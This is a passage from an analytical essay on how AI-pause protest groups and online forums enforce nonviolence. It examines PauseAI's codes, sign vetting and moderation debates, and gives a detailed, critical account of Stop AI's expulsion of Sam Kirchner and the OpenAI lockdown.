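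Another argument for firmly refusing violence doesn't fit neatly into either the moral or the strategic category. In an old essay against letting ends justify means, Yudkowsky argued that people are bad at judging when they do. People who seize power or kill for the greater good often feel sincere, and often turn out to have been serving themselves. So if someone concludes that a murder would save the world, the most likely explanation is that their reasoning has gone wrong. The rule against violence is based on consequences, but it is supposed to hold even when breaking it seems to have better consequences. It exists for the occasions when violence looks like a good idea, so an apparent success for violence wouldn't be enough to overturn it.

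That commitment is more reassuring than a bare prediction that violence will fail, but it needs explaining, and the explanation can itself make people nervous. One commenter on the 2026 essay observed that ordinary people are uneasy when someone argues at length that terrorism wouldn't work instead of just saying that it is wrong, because someone who reasons like that might reason their way to anything. The commenter thought that calling terrorism evil probably stands for something true, namely that people need to be able to trust each other even at the end of the world, and perhaps especially then. The commenter wasn't confident of being able to prove this.

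## Written rules on conduct, signs and language

A written rule turns a promise of nonviolence into instructions about behavior that other people can check. Protest organizers can't see a stranger's motives, but they can read the stranger's placard, and moderators can read what the stranger writes in a chat. A rule also needs someone to check that people follow it and someone with the authority to make an offender stop or leave. PauseAI and PauseAI US have spelled out much of this, while Stop AI has mostly just promised nonviolence.

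### PauseAI's codes

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest commits to the group's Protesters Code of Conduct, which has eight clauses. The first, on nonviolence, forbids aggression and provoking others to it. The stated reason, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message," is purely strategic. In the second clause, PauseAI asks protesters to respect everyone, including the police and bystanders, and to avoid offensive language and derogatory remarks. Under the third, on safety, they must report threatening behavior to the organizers or the police immediately. In the fourth, PauseAI asks them to welcome people from all backgrounds and to watch for their own biases, which has little to do with violence and would be nearly impossible to enforce.

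The fifth clause, on solidarity, is the broadest. Protesters promise to avoid actions or statements that might damage the movement's message or reputation. An organizer can use this to stop a joke about killing someone without proving it was a threat, but could also use it against an honest critic. The sixth requires protesters to obey the law and follow police instructions, unless these conflict with their rights or safety. The seventh requires them to report anyone they see breaking the code.

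Under the last clause, "Action over doom," protesters agree to focus on solutions and constructive dialogue. The hope is that a more positive mood will attract more people, and it may also make the movement safer. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack on Altman's home, argues that some frightened people have lost faith in democracy and that at worst this can end in violence. The post offers them "a vision of hope" and insists that PauseAI's members are not doomers. However, PauseAI also promises in its list of values that "We do not sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable." Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain may find it hard to be both hopeful and blunt.

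PauseAI's guide for protest organizers advises against swear words on signs because the media often won't publish them. PauseAI acknowledges that people have many reasons to be angry about AI, but tells them not to take their anger out on anyone near the protest, because "We need to be the good guys here."

The protest pledge lists no penalties for breaking it. Those are in PauseAI's general Code of Conduct, which applies to every event and online space. The code bans threats, stalking, name-calling, singling people out for ridicule, and carrying on after someone has asked you to stop. A clumsy remark isn't automatically a violation, but repeating it or arguing with the person who complained is.

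PauseAI's Safeguarding Protocol explains who decides. Suppose that someone on PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, writes that an AI executive deserves a scare at home. A server moderator should remove the message and report it to the Designated Safeguarding Contact, a named person who handles all such cases. The contact judges whether anyone is in immediate danger and whether to call the police. Meanwhile the contact can suspend the account, which doesn't count as a finding of fault. PauseAI then has seven possible responses:

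- an informal conversation or reminder
- a formal warning
- an agreement or conditions about future behavior
- removal from a particular event
- temporary suspension from PauseAI's spaces
- a permanent ban from all of them
- referral to the authorities

The contact can involve senior people, such as the chief executive, where necessary. PauseAI also reserves the right to pass on a report without the consent of the person who made it if there is a risk of serious harm. This matters because a friend who is worried about someone may ask the organizers to keep it confidential.

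The protocol has some gaps. It requires that people always have an independent way to complain about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders, but it lists the outside person who would receive those complaints as "to be confirmed." It describes no appeal for someone who thinks a ban was unfair. PauseAI also seems to have written most of it with dangers other than violence against strangers in mind. It has detailed rules about minors, photography and overnight events, and its warning signs are mostly signs that a person is being harmed. One of them, a sudden change in behavior, could also help a moderator notice someone who is about to hurt a stranger. PauseAI is supposed to review the protocol every year and after any significant incident, so it could easily add more warning signs of violence.

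### PauseAI US's checks on protests

PauseAI US explained its own system during the scare at OpenAI in November 2025. According to its statement, volunteers sign an agreement, the group plans protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site, and one volunteer is assigned to keep protesters from blocking the sidewalk. The global body, PauseAI, also has a volunteer agreement, and applicants are reminded to sign it on its recruitment page.

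Someone also checks the protest signs and sometimes rejects them. PauseAI US doesn't allow words or images that people could take as suggesting violence, even if the person holding the sign didn't mean it that way, and it gives blood as an example. It also forbids exaggerated or figurative language that could sound like a threat, which would presumably rule out "Heads must roll at OpenAI," even though it's a common expression. A photograph of a drawing of an executive with blood on his hands could circulate for years among people who know nothing else about the protest, even though the drawing accuses him rather than threatens him.

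This rule is easier to enforce than a general ban on violence because the organizer only has to look at a sign, and can do so before anything has gone wrong. It also burdens protesters very little, since anyone who loses a sign can borrow another. The main disadvantage is that the result depends on the checker's judgment, and some people will resent it when a cautious volunteer rejects a sign they meant as a joke.

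PauseAI US was describing itself when it badly needed to reassure people, which leaves some doubt about how strictly it follows these rules. Lying about its signs would be risky, though, because any reporter can go to a protest and look at them. PauseAI made a similar effort elsewhere when it advertised its march with Pull the Plug, another activist group, as "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police," partly so that families would feel able to come.

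Volunteers also get some training. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering with sign-making, lobbying practice, meetings and a protest. The attendee had read about PauseAI online and was pleasantly surprised by how reasonable its actual strategy was, including its emphasis on nonviolence. A weekend of making signs together probably teaches people what is acceptable better than a written code does, partly because they can see what everyone else is writing.

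### Stop AI's promise

Krueger (2026) writes in *You can't trust violence* that Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from its conception. The group's Proposal includes a promise of nonviolence, but the only consequence it sets for breaking that promise is condemnation. It doesn't say who would decide that someone had been violent, and it doesn't mention warnings, suspensions or expulsions. Stop AI still expelled Sam Kirchner in November 2025, so it could act without a written procedure.

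The Proposal's reasons for rejecting violence are strategic, like those in the first clause of PauseAI's pledge. Stop AI wrote that violence wouldn't work. It hoped to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold from Erica Chenoweth's research on overthrowing governments. It conceded that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either."

Some of the language around the promise was much less calming. The Proposal called the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It said that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead," and that activists should be prepared to die while helping people in China and Russia resist peacefully. None of this calls for violence, but it is close to the opposite of "action over doom." A reader who accepted all of it would believe that the government is illegitimate, time has nearly run out, and the approved method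 might fail.

Stop AI's messages have become more hopeful since it elected new leaders in 2025, and its promise now covers statements. This is an improvement, but no written rule requires the new tone. If a speaker gets carried away, PauseAI can cite a clause in its rules, while Stop AI would have to rely on its leaders' judgment, and future leaders might judge differently.

### What forums do when users discuss violence

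Users of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, were arguing about how to handle talk of violence before any of the protest groups existed. In 2012 Yudkowsky proposed letting moderators delete any post that advocated violence against identifiable real people or groups, or even asked about it. He thought that such posts made violence more likely and hurt the site's image, and that plenty of other forums banned them without harm.

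Many users objected in the discussion under *New censorship against hypothetical violence*. One pointed out that "violence" is hard to define, since gun control and taxes would count as violence if private individuals imposed them. Others asked whether the rule would cover wars, abortion, communism or a popular uprising. Someone warned that moderators who delete some content appear to endorse whatever they leave up. Another user thought that banning arguments for violence makes them seem stronger than they are, because people assume that nobody would bother to censor a bad argument. Several were bothered that the official reasons focused so much on public relations. The rule also had supporters, and one user predicted that Yudkowsky would get tired of enforcing it within a couple of years.

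LessWrong is now more permissive. After a user, Samin, publicly criticized its policy, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site's moderation, replied in Samin (2026), *There should be a discussion about LW's policy to allow...*, that he had set only one general rule, which lets users advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups. He would rather they do this in the open, where others can explain why it is a bad idea. If someone invited readers to help firebomb a company's office the next day, he would very likely delete the comment and report the commenter to the police. He decides most other cases as they come up, with some guidance from American law, which generally protects advocacy of violence unless it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking.

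LessWrong switched off private messages for the user whose comments prompted the dispute. The user's profile was also advertising for "cofounders" for some sort of cybercrime, and Habryka expected to ask for its removal. But the moderators left up a comment that Samin thought was specific enough to delete.

The Effective Altruism Forum has a stricter rule. According to Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, moderators may remove material that advocates major harm or illegal activities, or that people could easily perceive as doing so. They can also suspend or ban users, who can appeal. Moderators once banned a user for a month over a post that asked whether murdering people who eat meat could be ethical. Three moderators who weren't involved in that decision then reviewed it. They thought the forum needed some such rule, but they replaced the ban with a warning and a limit on how often the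 user could post. In a thread started by brook, moderators announced another one-month ban for promoting violence, but a reader of the user's public comments thought this description was inaccurate or at least misleading. *Some moderation team principles* acknowledges the danger of moderating too much, since users who can't predict what will get them banned may become afraid to post.

### Banning or rebutting

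The best argument for leaving such posts up is that a ban hides what people think. LessWrong developer jimrandomh worries that visible censorship would lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that others secretly sympathize with violence. Someone who posts a violent idea and gets dozens of downvotes and a page of objections learns that people reject it, but if the post disappeared, they could imagine that half the forum agreed. jimrandomh isn't worried that someone will talk the forum's users into individual violence, because the arguments against it are strong and there are always people eager to make them.

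Samin replied that readers can't learn much from the absence of support, because even without a ban, a respected user who privately favored violence would keep quiet to avoid trouble with the police or damage to the movement. That is true, and it makes the evidence imperfect, but a hundred people writing out their reasons is still better evidence than silence.

Samin's more serious worry is that violent people could use the forum to find each other. LessWrong is an obvious place for anyone interested in extinction from AI, and a lone attacker might struggle to get past good security without help. Rebuttals don't prevent this, because two people can ignore the replies and exchange email addresses. Samin also noticed that LessWrong limits how often unpopular users can post. Changing someone's mind usually takes more than one exchange, but a person whom others are trying to dissuade may be unable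 to answer them.

Open discussion also gives investigators evidence. jimrandomh compared demands to delete a violent post to demands to destroy footage from a police officer's body camera. Samin countered, reasonably, that moderators can hide a comment from the public and keep a copy for the police. Habryka added that people who might be attacked would especially want to know about the threat, which seems right, though someone could also warn them by phone.

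Inviting people with violent ideas to a forum to hear counterarguments, and then reporting them to the FBI, makes the invitation look like a trap. Samin still favored reporting them, and a friend of Samin's had reported the user in question. An openly stated policy of reporting credible plans will keep some people away, but it seems worth having because it avoids tricking anyone.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Samin would allow discussion of when violence is justified, and Habryka would delete an actual plan. They differ over cases in between, such as a comment favoring violence whose author readers can easily contact. Samin's position seems better here, because removing the comment or the contact details would barely limit the debate, and people could die if even one reader joined the author in an attack.

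LessWrong's approach may not suit a protest group. LessWrong has votes, threads that stay visible for years, and many users who enjoy writing rebuttals. On a busy chat server, a violent message might get one half-hearted reply before it scrolls out of sight, and a screenshot of it will show the group's name. PauseAI therefore has good reason to remove such messages, as its protocol requires, and to have a moderator talk to the person privately. Stop AI has also treated talk of violence on its forum as grounds for a ban. The private conversation matters most, because a ban alone leaves the person just as convinced and harder to monitor.

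### Murderers and weapons of mass destruction

Most angry speech about AI contains no call for violence, so a rule against such calls doesn't cover it. After the April attack, Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, urging people to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers," and especially "mass murderers" or "child murderers." He also urged them not to respond to attacks by saying "what did you expect," that the labs had brought violence on themselves, or that it was inevitable because nobody had stopped them. He asked this even of people who think these statements are accurate.

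He also said that people should feel free to state how likely they think extinction is, to say that one thing will lead to another if they are very confident that it will, and to call the creation of minds more powerful than ours an existential threat. In his view, people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because this is a claim about "Cause and effect" and, unlike calling everyone trying to build it a mass murderer, assigns no moral blame.

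This distinction matters, even though a listener who hears that superintelligence will kill everyone if built, and that a certain company is building it, can work out the rest. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, which hardly anyone at an AI company has, and people think that murderers deserve punishment. Calling someone a "murderer" therefore shifts the focus from a dangerous project to a guilty person, which gives an attacker someone to target.

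More surprisingly, Mowshowitz's list of acceptable language includes calling Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic, or similar AIs a "weapon of mass destruction." The phrase describes a machine, not a person, but governments have gone to war over weapons of mass destruction, so it may not calm people down. He did say he was open to changing his mind about particular phrases.

PauseAI goes further than Mowshowitz and treats avoiding personal attacks as part of nonviolence. Its post about respectful dialogue says it avoids such attacks because it considers them unethical as well as bad tactics. Around September 2026, it publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US. According to passages that readers quote in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it supported pointing out harmful actions but said that attacking people's character was "not aligned with our fundamental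 commitment to nonviolence." The criticism was clearly aimed at Holly Elmore, who often condemns people at AI companies in personal terms online, although her group has strict rules about what goes on a sign.

Many replies supported the split but not the reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties, but added that he wasn't endorsing every paragraph. One commenter called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, because people need to know whom they can trust. Liron Shapira defended moral judgments about people who knowingly advance a technology that may kill everyone, though he thought Elmore sometimes made them without enough argument. As a compromise, another commenter suggested that organizations stick to observable facts, such as a broken promise, and leave judgments of character to individuals.

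The compromise seems sensible. A group can have good reasons to forbid insults, but calling them violations of nonviolence makes the term less clear, because most people reserve "violence" for much worse acts. If a rude post and a firebomb both break the same commitment, outsiders learn less from hearing that someone has kept it. One commenter suspected that money was partly to blame, saying that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety, had refused to support anything resembling "calls for violence" and had defined these broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence.

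Elmore's call for "Nuremberg" trials of AI company employees was harder to classify. One reader saw it as a call for indirect violence by the state. Another replied that asking for a trial is the opposite of calling for violence, since courts exist so that people don't take revenge themselves. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between law and private attacks, and it is convincing for ordinary prosecutions. But critics pointed out that the original Nuremberg trials punished some crimes that nobody had defined beforehand, and lawful force in Yudkowsky's sense has to be predictable. The reader who defended trials answered that he wanted prosecutions only under existing law, such as the law against reckless endangerment. He also admitted that he would phrase the demand differently if he were starting over. The original trials ended in hangings, so it is unclear whether a volunteer's sign demanding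 Nuremberg trials would pass PauseAI US's own checks.

### Whether people may still say that AI could kill everyone

Some critics want much stricter limits. Mowshowitz quotes Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote after the attack that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to such behavior and had to stop. He also describes a White House official who treated talk about the logical consequences of building superintelligence as incitement. These critics object to the warning itself, so no change in wording could satisfy them.

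Mowshowitz replies that these critics skip the question of whether the warning is true. He quotes another user's summary of their position: either a new technology can't possibly threaten everyone's existence or, if it does, nobody may say so. His reply is strong, because silence about a real danger from AI would prevent the laws that could reduce it. Public health officials don't stop warning about a deadly virus because someone might attack a laboratory. Critics who think the danger isn't real can make that case with arguments about AI.

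The critics may be right that frightening claims push a few unstable people toward violence. Mowshowitz accepts that a group should look hard at its messages when violent people start to repeat them. That risk is a reason to choose words carefully, mention lawful ways to act and say plainly that attacks are wrong, but it doesn't justify hiding a danger from the millions of people who will never attack anyone. His limits are useful because they still allow every factual claim about AI. Someone who gives up the word "murderer" can still make the surely more alarming statement that a company's product has a one in four chance of killing everyone on Earth.

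### Who is bound by the rules

The rules work best on people who want to belong. A volunteer who hopes to speak at the next march has a reason to follow the code, and an organizer can cite it to remove a volunteer who breaks it. A signed agreement makes removal easier to justify, because the volunteer can't claim not to have known the rules. Signing won't stop someone who is planning an attack and is willing to lie.

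Joining PauseAI's chat server takes even less. PauseAI keeps the server open as part of a policy of discussing things in public. It can ban an account, but having one doesn't make someone a member. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted there 34 times, and Mowshowitz understood that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Stricter moderators would probably have found nothing to delete. PauseAI could close the server to everyone who hasn't signed the volunteer agreement, but it would lose many harmless newcomers, and an angry stranger would read about AI somewhere else.

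Groups have even less control over people who read but never post, because moderators cannot warn them and they have no membership to lose. These readers do see signs in news photographs, posts that call someone a murderer and replies to violent comments, so rules about language may affect them more than any rule about their own conduct.

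## Expelling a member and warning others: the Sam Kirchner case

Sam Kirchner helped start Stop AI and was central to it for more than a year, so its members were much more likely to notice a change in him than in a stranger who reads a website. In November 2025 he allegedly beat the group's leader, said he had given up on nonviolence, and disappeared. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Nearly everything known about that week comes from people he had fallen out with, and reporters who tried to reach him at the time got no answer.

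### The week before the lockdown

Kirchner, 27, had been an electrical technician and a neuroscience student before he moved from Seattle to the Bay Area. Techdirt reports that he then spent four months in a homeless shelter. He often told friends that AI might kill his sister. They found him hotheaded and dogmatic at times, but he had repeatedly promised nonviolence in public, and they believed him.

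On October 28, 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined only that year. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) calls him the interim leader. Hall wanted a more hopeful message because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down," as Morgan quotes him. Kirchner preferred the gloomy message. Hall later guessed that the change had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared."

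The two sides clashed at a planning meeting on Sunday, November 16, over the wording of material for a demonstration. According to Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, Kirchner got so upset that the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. Hall says Kirchner came back that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall says he refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money was for, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn didn't see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where doctors checked him for a concussion. Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form, which is decent evidence that somebody hurt him but doesn't identify who did.

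City Journal, citing Stop AI, wrote that Kirchner had wanted to buy a weapon with the money. Stop AI's statement said that Kirchner's behavior and his remarks about nonviolence made Hall fear that Kirchner might get a weapon. It did not say that Kirchner had planned to get one.

On Monday morning, by Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic but torn. He complained that the movement was too slow, said he didn't think nonviolence was working, and told Hall, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Only Hall has reported this remark. Kirchner's other complaints make it hard to read as a rueful joke from someone who had just hit a friend. Members of Stop AI then called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call.

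Stop AI then dealt with the matter privately for several days. It says that later on the day of the assault, Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Hall says Kirchner apologized the next morning, so there may have been two conversations. Members were still in touch with him on Thursday evening.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted, "I am no longer part of Stop AI." Four hours later he was supposed to join a press conference on the courthouse steps with the other defendants in the blockade case. The invitation named him as a speaker, though Stop AI may have sent it before the fight. Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter came without him, and Reichstadter told reporters, "I'm willing to do whatever it nonviolently takes."

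When Kirchner also missed the court hearing, members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with nobody there. His laptop and phone were inside, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The members called the police again and tried to reach security staff at the big AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has supported Stop AI's protests, says he also phoned the companies' security teams.

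### The lockdown

Shortly before 11 that morning, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man who was making threats and meant to hurt people at an address near OpenAI's offices. WIRED found a recording of police radio traffic that included the suspect's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that afternoon and sent them three pictures of the man. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity."

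The police said callers had told them Kirchner threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. These statements are hard to reconcile, because Kirchner's own colleagues made a series of 911 calls about him, and Morgan writes that a warning from a Stop AI member led to the lockdown. Both could still be honest. A caller may have heard something from Kirchner that the group's leaders didn't know about. Or a caller may have said only that he might get a weapon and go after OpenAI, and this fear was turned into a threat as it was relayed to a dispatcher and then over the radio.

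City Journal said it was unclear whether the man near OpenAI was Kirchner. But if the caller was a friend describing what Kirchner might do, there may have been no man there. Nobody has publicly reported seeing Kirchner near OpenAI.

### Kirchner's whereabouts and legal position

Judge Maria Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner on November 21 because he had missed the hearing in the blockade case, KQED reported. The warrant was unrelated to the alleged assault or the alleged threats. In early December the police were still looking for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous.

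Some of his friends thought he had gone camping, which would fit the missing bicycle and gear. Hall told SFGATE, in *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, that he had spent two and a half weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for Kirchner, worried that he would hurt himself or someone else. Members blamed the missed hearing for the loss of their subpoena to Sam Altman. That may be only partly right, since Evangelista had ruled on November 21 that the trial judge should decide on the subpoena, and the court didn't throw it out until December.

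Goldman reported on April 15, 2026, that Kirchner was still missing. It is unclear what has happened to him since or whether the warrant is still open. Because he was missing, no court had tested Hall's account by then. There is no public evidence that Kirchner ever had a weapon or attacked anyone at an AI company.

### Stop AI's statement

Stop AI published its statement on Saturday, November 22. The group opened by committing itself to nonviolence and the protection of human life, and in the same sentence stated its goal of banning superintelligence everywhere and permanently. OpenAI employees who had been stuck in the office on Friday afternoon may not have wanted to read about the ban so soon afterward. But the group was direct in the rest of the opening paragraphs, where it named Kirchner and said that he had assaulted a colleague over money and renounced nonviolence.

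In its account, Stop AI refers to Kirchner as "one of our members," an odd description of a cofounder who had spoken through the group's bullhorn and given its interviews. The phrase is accurate, but someone who knew nothing about Stop AI would picture a recent recruit on the fringes. It reads as an attempt to make the problem seem smaller, which was never likely to work because reporters could easily look him up. It also understated what the group had done. Stop AI could have pointed out that expelling a founder is harder than expelling a newcomer.

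Stop AI mentioned the expulsion in a few words at the end of a sentence, after the money and the call to the police. It didn't say what day it expelled Kirchner or who made the decision. By Friday morning Kirchner was telling people he had left, so the split may have happened earlier in the week.

Stop AI disavowed "his actions in the strongest possible terms." It didn't denounce Kirchner as a person, which left room for the appeal at the end. The only violent act it could disavow was the assault on Hall, since nobody had been attacked at OpenAI.

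The warning was the best part of Stop AI's response because it gave security staff facts they could use and was open about what the group didn't know. Stop AI described the unlocked home and said that it didn't know where Kirchner was or what he intended, but thought he "may be a danger to himself or others." It also made an embarrassing admission about its judgment earlier in the week: "We did not believe he posed an immediate threat." A group that cared only about its image would have left that out, because it invites people to ask why the warning hadn't come sooner.

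The group then addressed Kirchner directly, writing "We care about you" and "Please let us know you're okay." It added that, as far as it knew, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from." The last lines were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

A reader of the forum post that collected the statements called this slogan "really inappropriate," because hundreds of people had spent the day anxious that the group's cofounder might come for them, possibly with a weapon. That criticism seems clearly right. Fighting talk was normal for Stop AI, and an earlier press release had promised to protest against OpenAI "until our death," but after a threat, a frightened employee can't be expected to know that "win" refers to a treaty. The slogan comes straight after the message to Kirchner, who had complained that the movement was getting nowhere, so its author may have wanted to tell him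 that peaceful protest would still succeed, but in that case it should have been sent to him privately.

The same reader disliked the statement's words about a line and wasn't sure what they meant. The reader thought that Kirchner's time working on AI "in any capacity has to be over" and that Stop AI didn't seem to agree. Someone replied that the group presumably meant he hadn't harmed anyone in real life yet. That can't be quite right, because the statement had just accused him of assaulting a colleague, so Stop AI must have meant something worse, such as a shooting.

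It was sensible to tell Kirchner that he hadn't ruined his life, because someone who thinks he already has is less likely to hold back. But to everyone else, the sentence sounded as if the assault on Hall hardly counted, and the word "yet" can't have reassured anyone at OpenAI.

It also isn't clear what Kirchner was being invited to come back to. The group should have said that it meant a return to his friends and an ordinary life, not to Stop AI. Kaufmyn made the ambiguity worse a few months later, when Gazetteer SF asked about Kirchner at a press conference. She turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch, adding that they could all learn from past mistakes and "go forward in unity and fight this together." This was a warm message to a missing friend, but it also sounded like an offer to take back a man the group had expelled for violence.

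### PauseAI US's statement

PauseAI US hadn't worked with Kirchner for more than a year and had no news of him, but its name led people to think otherwise. So its statement, reprinted in the forum post *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, was mostly about PauseAI US itself. It condemned violence, called Stop AI "a completely separate organization" and mentioned the two groups' old disagreement about illegal protest.

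In the last paragraph, PauseAI US disclosed that it had held a protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI on February 12, 2024, before Stop AI existed, when he was organizing under the name "No AGI." It said that it had done most of the organizing and that the protest had met its usual standards on nonviolence and the law.

This disclosure makes the rest of the statement easier to believe, because a group trying to distance itself from a suspect would prefer not to mention a day when they stood outside the same company together. PauseAI US may have disclosed it because someone would probably have found out anyway, but that is still better than waiting for a reporter to ask. The disclosure is also consistent with the claim about separation, which covered only the time after Stop AI's founding.

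PauseAI US did not address Kirchner directly or ask anyone who had seen him to call the police. It may have thought his friends should do that. The global body, PauseAI, similarly told the press that it had "no affiliation with him or his organization." These replies protected two law-abiding groups from being unfairly linked to him, but gave a security guard little useful information. Stop AI's statement was clumsier but more useful, because Stop AI was the only one of the three with anything to report.

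### Removing, warning and staying in contact

After Kirchner allegedly beat Hall, the other members had a duty to remove him from the group, both for Hall's sake and because he could otherwise have kept using its name and money. They also had to warn anyone he might attack, while staying in contact with him because he was their friend and seemed to be in a crisis.

Expelling a member makes it harder to stay in contact with him. Kirchner had moved to another state for this cause, and Stop AI was mostly a handful of people who had once shared a house, so he lost his work and much of his company in the same week. A member who still hopes to be forgiven has a reason to listen, and he may stop listening once he has nothing left to lose. Stop AI still should not have kept Kirchner. Hall would have had to work next to a man who had put him in the hospital, and every other member would have learned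 that founders can get away with violence.

The usual solution is for the leaders to expel the person while a friend who had no part in the quarrel keeps calling. Stop AI, which at one point had four full-time members and about fifteen part-time volunteers, was too small to do this well. Hall was the victim and the main witness, and he also led the group that had to decide what to do. He seems to have behaved generously, since he spent a long time searching for Kirchner afterwards, but someone in his position shouldn't have had to judge how dangerous Kirchner was. Under PauseAI's rules, a safeguarding contact makes that judgment, and a small group could ask an outsider to do it.

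Warning the police about someone can end contact with them, because people who learn that their friends have called the police may stop answering the phone. It is unknown whether Kirchner knew about Monday's call. A warning can also endanger the person, because officers who expect an armed man may be quicker to shoot. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, described Kirchner in a post on X as an early activist who "had a mental health crisis and went missing," and asked people to "Act with care. Find Sam." The police were describing him as potentially armed and dangerous. Both descriptions could be true, and someone who believed only one would respond in the wrong way.

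When these duties conflict, warning has to come first if the danger is serious. Kirchner's friends had chosen to know him and could decide to take a risk for him, but the receptionist at OpenAI had made no such choice. Friends can still help the person by making the warning exact, saying what they heard, what they only fear, and that he may need help. Stop AI's public statement did this fairly well. The version that went out over police radio was poor, either because the original source worded it badly or because someone repeated it badly.

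The group responded promptly at the beginning and end of the week. Hall refused the money immediately. Members called the police within about a day of the assault, which many people wouldn't do to a friend who had just apologized. On Friday they found the apartment empty and called the police and the companies the same day.

The days in between are harder to defend. Stop AI apparently didn't warn the companies until Friday, although by Monday Hall had been beaten, had heard Kirchner give up on nonviolence and feared he might get a weapon. In the group's favor, Kirchner had apologized, was still talking to them and, as far as they knew, hadn't named a target. They may also have expected the police to pass the information on. But a worry serious enough to report to the police also justified a quiet call to OpenAI, whose guards already knew Kirchner from the blockades. With a call on Monday,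 the guards could have watched for him at the door without sending his picture to the whole staff, and Friday might have been calmer.

The group also had a reason to hope the problem would go away. Kirchner was a defendant in its trial, which was due to begin that Friday and which the group had planned for months as a publicity event. Nobody has shown that this affected its decisions, but any organization in that position should assume that it might and consult someone with no stake in the event.

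The group was probably right to name Kirchner publicly on Saturday, though this decision was less clear-cut. WIRED had left his name out of its report, and a search for his name will now bring up the accusation for the rest of his life, whatever he did or didn't do. But he was missing, his name had already gone out over police radio, and strangers couldn't help find him or avoid him without knowing who he was.

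Of its duties, Stop AI had the most time to stay in contact with Kirchner, and the need to do so began well before November. Kaufmyn told Morgan, "I could tell he was really depressed," and said she had wanted to help but found him guarded. Another activist had sometimes urged him to tone it down and take a breath. In a press release the previous year, Kirchner had said he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. An adviser to the group later wrote of feeling responsible for "not having picked up on the possibility" that Kirchner could go so far. The adviser had known of friction over how to coordinate but had not expected him to go that far.

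It is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight, because a man who said he was willing to die for the cause would hardly have stood out in a group whose written plans told activists to be prepared to die. Groups have good reason to be careful with extreme language, since it makes it harder to tell when somebody means it. Stop AI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Members of Extinction Rebellion have been teaching it what they call "regenerative culture," which means building healthy relationships by looking after one another. This should help members notice sooner when a friend is in crisis, but they will still need to agree on who calls the police.

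People outside the group also tried to reach Kirchner. John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed him in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement." The appeal was decent, but the argument was an odd choice for someone who had reportedly decided that nonviolence was failing. Stop AI's simpler "We care about you" seems more likely to get an answer. Sherman also deleted the interview, titled "Go to Jail to Stop AI," from YouTube and the podcast services. This may have kept Kirchner's angriest talk from spreading, but it also made it harder to study how he had sounded a year earlier.

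### Reichstadter's removal and other expulsions

Stop AI's other founder, Reichstadter, left much more quietly. Morgan dates the departure to August 2025 and attributes it to internal disputes. In an April 2026 post, published four days after the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI said Reichstadter had been "removed" but gave no specific reason. If Morgan's date is right, Reichstadter was gone about three months before Kirchner allegedly hit anyone, which suggests the two removals were not a single purge of violent members.

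It is also unclear how complete the break was. Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn at the courthouse in November 2025 and at City Hall in early 2026, where Gazetteer SF took him to be a current affiliate of the group and called him "arguably the most radical" one. They were codefendants, which partly explains their appearing together. But a group that had expelled someone for being dangerous would hardly have let him speak at its press conference months later. A quarrel over leadership or tactics seems more likely.

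Nothing suggests that his 2024 post about AI developers and bullets led to his departure, though it would have been an obvious reason to remove him. He stayed in the group for about a year after writing it, and Stop AI hasn't mentioned it when explaining why he left. Stop AI named the two men together in April 2026, when it badly needed to look strict, and so let readers assume that it had dealt with both for the same kind of offense.

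Kirchner's is the only well-documented expulsion from these protest groups over violence or a threat. Holly Elmore had earlier removed him and Reichstadter over lawbreaking, and the man accused of the April attack stopped posting on Stop AI's forum before anyone had to ban him. Groups may well have removed other people privately, and they would have good reasons not to announce it, including the risk of libeling someone who had only made a bad joke.

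## Public condemnations after the attack on Sam Altman's home

Kirchner had helped found Stop AI, so the group could hardly deny responsibility for dealing with him. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had only posted on the groups' forums, and they badly wanted the public to know that he wasn't one of them. Several well-known writers on extinction risk also condemned the attack, though they differed in what they said about Altman, the movement and why violence is wrong.

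### The attack and the criminal case

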